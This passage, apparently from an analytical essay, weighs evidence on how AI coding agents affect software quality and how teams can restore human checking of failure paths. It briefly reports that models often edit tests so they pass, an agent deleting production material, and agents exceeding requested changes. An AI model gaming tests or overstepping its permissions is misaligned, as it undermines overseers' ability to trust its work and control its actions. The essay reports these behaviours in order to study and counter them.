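| 2 March 2026, delivery times | An engineer probably followed outdated advice from an AI tool | Human error based on bad AI advice | None |
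| 5 March 2026, checkout | Somebody skipped the approval process | Human error | None |
| Other retail incidents that week | Amazon's reply gives no specific cause | Unknown | None |

None of these accounts lists unchecked error handling as a cause, but it could have contributed. Amazon says its systems allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have", which might mean that some code handled a failure badly, or only that one person's change could affect too many systems. To find out, someone would have to trace each incident through the code, as Yuan and colleagues did for 198 failures.

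The incidents also can't show whether AI tools made outages more common. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble, and how often Amazon's site failed before engineers used these tools.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company that tracks all its changes can provide better evidence. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI raised the company's output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. The range is wide because output also rose for everyone at once in early 2026, and they couldn't tell how much of that came from AI.

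By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. Human checking became much thinner over the same period:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
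| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, yet the share of changes that the company had to undo fell slightly. That share should have risen if human reviewers had been preventing many serious, obvious failures.

### What a revert captures

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. Teams usually revert a change when it causes problems soon after merging and undoing it is quicker than fixing it.

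Suppose an agent writes a version of the `save_customer` function that crashes on every save. Users complain within minutes, and the team reverts the change. A version with an empty error handler would work until the database becomes unreachable, perhaps six months later. By then, other code may depend on the function, so the engineers would probably repair the handler and leave the rest alone. They might not find the fault, because the handler discards the error.

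Reverts capture visible failures much better than silent defects. The revert rate can also change for reasons unrelated to code quality. Teams sometimes revert sound code because their plans have changed. If agents make repairs quicker, teams may fix faulty changes they would once have reverted, lowering the revert rate even if the code is no better.

He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. They interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were about as likely to open a bug fix as a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This check is rough because the data didn't show which files each change touched.

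The researchers also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs, which would be a benefit of AI, or fixing new ones.

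The revert rate could have stayed steady even if the lost human review was useful. Reviewers may have kept reading the riskiest changes, or better models may have made fewer obvious mistakes. Human review may also have caught problems that rarely lead to a revert. On GitHub, more than half of the human comments that Cynthia and colleagues labelled were about making code easier to maintain.

### Follow-up fixes

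Looking for later fixes can reveal some of the defects that reverts miss. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did this for merged pull requests in popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. For each one, they searched for a later pull request that:

- merged in the same project within 30 days
- had a label classifying it as a fix
- changed at least one of the same files, not counting files such as changelogs that almost every pull request touches

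Many of these candidates were unrelated to the earlier change, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read both pull requests and judge whether the later one fixed something the earlier one had introduced. One researcher relabelled a sample and agreed with 54 of the 60 fixes the model had identified. Agreement was equally good for agent and human pull requests.

By this measure, 3.68% of agent merges (74 of 2,012) needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of human merges (95 of 4,063). Some projects fix bugs more quickly than others, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agent and human merges within each of the 218 projects that had both, then combined the results. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This comparison accounts for differences between projects but not for differences in task size or difficulty.

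The gap is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges. It may also be an artefact of the search for fixes, which covered only pull requests in the dataset. That dataset included just 5,044 merged human pull requests, and popular projects usually have far more. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects, of which agents had written only 9,428.

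If the dataset is missing many human pull requests, it is also missing many of the fixes that people made. This would make human code look better than it was, because people opened 89% of the fixes to human merges but only 27% of the fixes to agent merges. If the dataset contained only half of the fixes made by people, the true fix rates would be roughly 4.7% for agents and 4.4% for humans, and the difference would almost disappear.

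The same problem could affect the paper's finding that agents "largely finish their own job". The agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the fixes found, but the true share would be lower if the search missed fixes by people. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. The second figure covers every kind of modification, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it suggests people still do most of the maintenance.

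Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agent pull requests were about equally or less likely to introduce bugs. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Together, the two studies suggest that agents' code from 2025 needed about as many fixes as human code, or somewhat more.

A count of fixes includes only the defects that somebody found, so a project that tests agents' code thoroughly will look worse than one that never checks. The 30-day limit also excludes most faults that appear only during a rare outage. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted came within the first week.

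### How long defects and code survive

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI coding assistants had introduced into public projects. These were warnings from static analysis, which inspects code without running it. Of these, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, including some more than nine months old.

The paper describes an overly broad exception handler that the project fixed within hours, and an undefined variable that took 42 days to fix. The quick fix shows that people sometimes correct poor error handling promptly, but one example isn't enough to tell how often. An undefined variable usually causes an error as soon as the program reaches it, so this one may have lasted because that line seldom ran, which is also why faults in error-handling code last.

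Many static analysis warnings are harmless, so the 22.7% isn't a rate of surviving bugs. It also doesn't show whether issues that people introduce last for more or less time.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* compares how long agent and human code lasts. Code by GitHub Copilot disappeared at about 65% of the rate of human code, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 95%. The paper found no clear difference for Devin, another agent, but it had too few projects to detect one unless Devin's code disappeared at more than three times the human rate or less than a third of it. The paper also found no evidence that agent code needs more defect fixes. However, *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which projects removed agent and human code at similar rates but made more corrective changes to the agent code.

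Long survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because engineers keep code that works well, code they don't understand and code they have no reason to open. The empty handler in `save_customer` could survive for years and count in the agent's favour.

Researchers could test failure paths more directly by randomly sampling merged agent and human changes, making the database or network fail, and recording what each program shows the user. They could also compare changes that people reviewed closely with changes approved without comment, which would help show whether weaker checking was responsible. The closely reviewed changes might be riskier to begin with, so a fair comparison would need to assign reviewers at random.

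### Would senior sign-off help?

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon's briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers need no such sign-off. According to internal documents described by NDTV, Amazon did introduce a 90-day policy requiring two people to review any code change to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and the NDTV account can both be true, because the policy as described applies whether or not an engineer used AI.

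Whatever Amazon required, a senior sign-off rule would have helped with some of its incidents more than others. The incident on 2 March is the best case for the rule, because a senior engineer might well have known that the wiki was out of date. On 5 March, somebody had already skipped an approval process, so another approval would have achieved little unless the deployment system enforced it. The December deletion was an action by an agent, not a code change waiting for review, so Amazon's own remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, fits it better.

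Experience probably helps somewhat with code in general, as it seemed to in the booking-system experiment. But the reported rule specifies who must approve a change but not what they should examine, so a senior engineer could satisfy it by reading the summary, confirming that the tests pass and clicking "approve".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer notices 50% of defects on the happy path but only 10% of faulty error handlers. With a second, equally good reviewer working independently, the two would notice 75% of the happy-path defects but only 19% of the faulty handlers. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because people who check in similar ways tend to miss the same things. A single reviewer who deliberately made the database fail would notice many more of the faulty handlers.

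The rule would also create a lot of work. In one part of the analysis, the company that He and colleagues studied had 163 engineers below senior level and 181 at senior level or above. If the junior group wrote pull requests at the company's average rate in April 2026, and 90% of those pull requests were AI-authored, each engineer in the senior group would have to sign off about 36 extra changes a month. The median reviewer there wrote comments in about three reviews a month, so most of these sign-offs would probably be quick approvals. Restricting the rule to critical systems would leave more time for each change.

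## Interventions meant to restore checking of failure cases

A sign-off rule changes who approves an agent's code. Other proposals are meant to change how closely engineers pay attention, what evidence they see, how the team organises review, or how much code anyone has to read. Little of the evidence for these other proposals comes from studies of coding agents.

| What the proposal changes | Examples | Closest test |
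|---|---|---|
| The engineer's attention | Questions before accepting, planted errors | Meal choices, writing tasks, and students using code completion |
| The evidence on the screen | Diagrams, lists of untested failures | A 16-person experiment with a coding agent and a diagram |
| The review process | Rotating reviewers, auditing approvals, pausing before risky steps | A survey of developers who use agents |
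| The need to read code | Machine-checked proofs | Proofs that an AI model wrote for 123 libraries |

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before accepting a machine's answer, for example by asking for their own judgement first. Doctors already used checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried cognitive forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time.

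Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
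| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice, but it made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions. Judging from the figures, people with forcing did about five points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled the gain. If that loss is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be useful for code, where accepting a serious defect usually does much more harm than doubting a correct change.

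People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the system and their wish to use it didn't differ significantly. The abstract's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best is therefore stronger than the results support. People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but that would probably happen with any design.

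The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups choose the right ingredient to remove. It raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

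*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports a similar difference in a 2025 experiment on partial explanations by de Jong and others. Participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing may therefore do little for an engineer who is new to Go and doesn't know how its functions report errors.

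### Questions about an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to the way engineers use agents. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and put errors into three of them. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan before giving feedback. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group was asked to do neither.

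According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". However, the group given these questions differed significantly only from the group given what-if questions, which accepted flawed work most often. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The paper also has an unexplained contradiction. In its adjusted statistical model, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy instead of the highest. The model also reverses the ranking of the tasks, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Either way, this experiment only weakly supports adding questions to an agent's plan.

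The poor results for what-if questions are a little discouraging, because "what if the database is down?" is a question of that kind. But Ghosh and colleagues generated theirs from a template and asked about changes to the plan, not outside failures. Their participants also couldn't run anything to find the answer, whereas an engineer can. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful than the ones about assumptions, so engineers' preferences aren't a good basis for choosing between such designs.

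Any of these effects may fade. De Jong points out that most experiments last a single session, and that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking. An engineer who sees "Have you considered edge cases?" on every change will probably soon click "yes" automatically.

### Attention checks

An attention check is a planted error that shows whether somebody is reading. Hutchison and colleagues used these checks in their code completion tool, which suggested one line at a time to 55 students. The tool occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit the student's task, such as `count--` when the program needed `count++`. A student who accepted the line failed the check.

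Accepting suggestions with the Tab key correlated strongly with failing checks (0.73), but part of this correlation is built into the measure, since a student who accepts every suggestion must fail every check. Failing checks correlated only weakly with the number of the task's tests passed (−0.17).

The students didn't know about the checks and got no feedback on them, so the study measured attention without trying to raise it. Hutchison and colleagues suggest feedback as a next step. Results improved after feedback in the booking-system experiment, which is a reason to try this with agents too.

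A team could plant a known defect in a copy of one in every twenty changes made by an agent, send the copy for review, and tell the reviewer about the defect afterwards. Some of the planted defects should be faulty error handlers, because planting only defects such as an incorrect `count--` would train reviewers to look only for wrong lines on the happy path. The team would also need a reliable way to prevent the altered copy from being merged.

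### Diagrams, voice and forced reflection

Catalan and colleagues propose diagrams, voice and cognitive forcing to keep engineers engaged with coding agents, but they did not test any of these in the Excel sessions. They describe cognitive forcing as disrupting the AI's reasoning, whereas in the meal experiment the design interrupted the person and the AI's advice stayed the same.

If a team does use forcing, it should probably come just before the engineer accepts the code. The four engineers were already thinking hard about the plan, so another question at the planning stage would add less.

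Diagrams could help engineers check failure paths if a tool draws them from the finished code. In a flowchart of a function that saves customer records, an arrow from "insert fails" to "user sees 'Saved'" would make the mistake obvious. But if the agent draws the chart from its plan, the chart might show a "handle database error" step that is missing from the code.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which eight people used a real coding agent with a diagram interface showing a graph of the project, and eight used the agent without the graph. The experiment covers comprehension, task performance, mental load and trust. With groups this small, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, which is nearly as large as the biggest difference in the zic-zac-zoe study.

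Voice seems less suitable for explaining code. Catalan and colleagues cite research in which AI voices in learning systems reduced perceived mental load and improved recall, but an agent produces a lot of text, and an engineer can't skim or search speech. A short spoken warning, such as "this script replaces an existing file", could be more useful. Two of the four participants looked away from the laptop while Cline worked, and they would still have heard it.

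### A list of failures nobody has tested

A tool could also show engineers what the tests leave out. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) suggests that AI-written tests can reveal gaps in coverage earlier, as long as people review those tests.

Measuring coverage alone would not reveal the problems with the Excel script. The script has no error handling, yet one successful run on a folder with a dashboard sheet executes every line and gives 100% coverage. A coverage tool reports only existing lines that did not run, so it can't flag a missing handler.

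A better tool would start from the request and from the operations that can fail. It could split the request into separate requirements, find each place where the code opens a file, saves one or contacts another system, and then look for a test that makes that operation fail. For the Excel script, the list might look like this:

| Item | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy column C into column E | The request | One run gave the right result |
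| Exactly one workbook has a dashboard sheet | Implied by "the one" in the request | None |
| Opening a workbook can fail | The call to `load_workbook` | None |
| Saving the result can fail | The call to `save` | None |

The engineer can use the last three rows to see where to look without reading the code. An AI model could suggest further items, and *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) describes models as exceptionally good at finding edge cases that people miss. But the paper also warns that models often change tests to make them pass, so the tool should mark any test that the agent wrote or edited.

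A tool that shows engineers which operations can fail should keep the list short. In the zic-zac-zoe study, Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their programs better when the code had fewer comments. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that more explanation helps. In a large program, thousands of operations can fail, so the tool would have to rank them by how much damage a failure could do.

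A test of such a list could easily measure the wrong outcome. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for experiments that measure whether reviewers actively verify AI output, as well as which interface they prefer. Researchers could repeat the booking-system experiment with errors planted in failure paths and give the list to half of the programmers.

### Naming three failures and causing them

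Engineers can do much of this checking without a special tool. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends that engineers name the failure they expect before they see the test results. They can then use fault injection, which means deliberately causing an error to see how the program responds.

For the Excel script, suppose the engineer expects trouble if no sheet matches, a workbook is unreadable, or the disk is full. Before opening any test results, they write down what the script should do in each case. Then they copy the folder, so the original files are safe, and cause the failures one at a time.

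The first two only require changes to the files. A full disk is harder to arrange, so the engineer can replace the save operation with one that always fails:

```python
import runpy
from unittest.mock import patch
from openpyxl import Workbook

with patch.object(Workbook, "save", side_effect=OSError("disk full")):
    runpy.run_path("copy_dashboard.py")
```

| Failure | How the engineer causes it | What the script should do | What it does |
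|---|---|---|---|
| No dashboard sheet | Renames the sheet and leaves last week's output in the folder | Report that it found no match | Ends normally, with last week's output still there |
| Unreadable workbook | Saves a text file as `broken.xlsx` | Name the file and warn that the search is incomplete | Stops with a Python error, possibly after writing the output |
| Full disk | Runs the code above | Report the failed save and keep the old output | Stops with a Python error, and the old output survives |

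The missing sheet is the most serious of these, because the script appears to have worked. If the script opens the good workbook before the unreadable one, it will already have written a new `output.xlsx` when it stops, and the engineer may not realise that the search was incomplete.

The full-disk result is partly misleading. The simulated save fails before it touches the old file, but openpyxl's real save empties the existing file before writing the new one, so last week's output could be lost if the disk were really full. Fault injection tests only the failure that the engineer simulates, which can be less damaging than the real one. A safer script would save under a temporary name and replace the old file only after the save had succeeded.

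In the booking-system experiment, programmers often checked without any particular requirement in mind and sometimes misread evidence that revealed the defect. Writing down the expected behaviour first addresses both problems. An engineer who has written "report that it found no match" is less likely to assume the code worked when no message appears.

This is indirect evidence, since those programmers didn't try the routine. The three failures an engineer guesses may also be the obvious ones. A fair experiment would give everyone the same amount of time and compare engineers who named failures first with engineers who received a general instruction to test errors.

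### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

Yu and colleagues propose three responses to rising approval rates on GitHub but did not test any of them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent pull requests, audit long runs of consecutive approvals, and show reviewers their own approval trends alongside data on later defects.

Rotating reviewers makes sense if habituation caused the rise in approvals and if some reviewers see far more agent code than others. It would achieve little at a company where agents write 90% of the pull requests, because every reviewer would still see mostly agent code. It could also do harm by moving people away from the parts of the program they know. If approvals rose because the code improved, rotation would bring that harm without any benefit.

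A long run of approvals isn't suspicious in itself. A reviewer who rightly approves 90% of changes has a 35% chance of approving the next ten in a row. An audit of ten approvals can give false reassurance. If 5% of approved changes have a serious defect, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten has one. A team would need to audit 59 randomly chosen approvals for a 95% chance of including at least one defective change.

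Audits therefore seem more useful for estimating how often a team approves defective code than for catching individual reviewers. To make that estimate, the team should include random approvals as well as long runs, and the auditor should cause a few failures instead of rereading the change. The results would also improve the personal dashboards, which could otherwise show a long record of success because no outage had yet exposed the faulty handlers.

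These interventions don't help if the software lets people bypass a rejection. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, which stops the change. At Manji's company, conditional approvals were only advisory, because GitHub merged the changes without the required fix. A team can check its gate by rejecting a harmless test change and trying to merge it.

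### Where developers want agents to stop

Having agents pause at particular steps is a more targeted way to get a developer's attention. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about when agents should check in. The most relevant answers were before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions are ambiguous (57%).

Having the agent pause when a request is ambiguous could be very useful for failure paths, because requests often don't specify how to handle them. An agent writing `save_customer` could stop and ask what to do if the database is unreachable, and the engineer would then have to decide. However, the agent has to notice that the request doesn't cover outages, and it may overlook this for the same reason the engineer did.

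More developers had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they asked for were more likely than other developers to want an agent to pause when it departed from the plan (59% against 34%).

People may not use the pause before an action to think about it. Although 63% of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% did so, which was not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. Wu and colleagues caution that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

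Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so knowing of an incident may not have made them less careful. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warnings or training would be enough.

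People who inspected code diffs skipped close review less often when approving four of the seven types of action. Those who checked edge cases were more careful with destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later experiments, that approval requests should show what the action will change, so that people have something concrete to check.

More pauses could also backfire. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.22), and causation could run in either direction.

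Checkpoints and rollback reduce the need for pauses by making mistakes easier to undo. One respondent would give agents much more freedom "if it were difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure". Rollback helps less with silent failures, because somebody has to discover the failure before undoing it, and by then months of customer records may have gone unsaved.

### Proofs instead of reading

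For some properties, a machine-checked proof can replace reading the code. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. People needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

A proof, unlike a test, can cover every input within stated limits. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. For example, one proof in the project shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the programs' results are correct.

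The same limit applies to error handling. The original `save_customer` function could have a valid proof that it never crashes, and its empty handler would make that proof easier. The engineer needs to state a property about failures, such as:

- If the function returns "Saved", the database has confirmed the record.

The function with the empty handler violates this property, so an attempt to prove it would fail. But a useless function that always returned "Not saved" would satisfy it, so the engineer also needs a second property:

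- If the database confirms the record, the function returns "Saved".

A function could meet both conditions and still lose the record during an outage, as long as it reported the loss to the user. If the business needs the record to be kept, keeping it is a third property. The proof also relies on assumptions about the database, such as that it never confirms a record it hasn't stored.

Proofs therefore reduce the amount of code that people have to read, but somebody still has to think of the failures. They are worthwhile for important functions, because a few lines of stated properties are much easier to review than several hundred lines of code. For a one-off script like the one in the Excel sessions, causing three failures by hand will usually take less work than writing a proof.

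### Does the extra work cancel the benefit of using an agent?

Questions, pauses and audits all take time, and companies adopt agents to save time. De Jong expects workplaces that measure speed or output to resist tools that slow people down, especially when a competitor sells a faster tool. This is a serious objection to slowing every change equally, but a weaker one to checks that depend on a change's risk.

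Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team merges 100 agent changes a week and that 10% have a defect. Twenty of the changes affect payments or customer records. A defect in one of these takes 50 hours to deal with, while a defect in any of the other 80 takes two. A 15-minute check finds half of the defects.

| | Check all 100 | Check the 20 high-risk changes | Check those 20 and 8 random others |
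|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 25 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| Losses avoided | 58 hours | 50 hours | 50.8 hours |
| Net benefit | 33 hours | 45 hours | 43.8 hours |

In this example, even the uniform check is worthwhile overall, and delegation would still save time if the agent saved more than 15 minutes per change. But each routine check takes 15 minutes and saves only six on average. The random checks in the last column take the team a little over an hour a week and let it learn whether its routine changes are as safe as it thinks.

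The risk-based approach depends on recognising which changes are risky. If the team mistook half of the high-risk changes for routine ones and still checked 20 changes, the net benefit would fall to 21 hours, which is worse than checking everything. In this example, the team has to identify more than 15 of the 20 high-risk changes to do better than checking everything.

Leaving that judgement to each engineer looks unwise. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers.

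Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions. Teams could also agree on simple rules for failure checks, based on what the code does. For example, a team could require fault injection for any change that writes customer data, moves money, deletes something or catches a broad class of errors. A tool can detect most of these changes, so a two-line change to an error handler would get the check even if it looked too small to matter.
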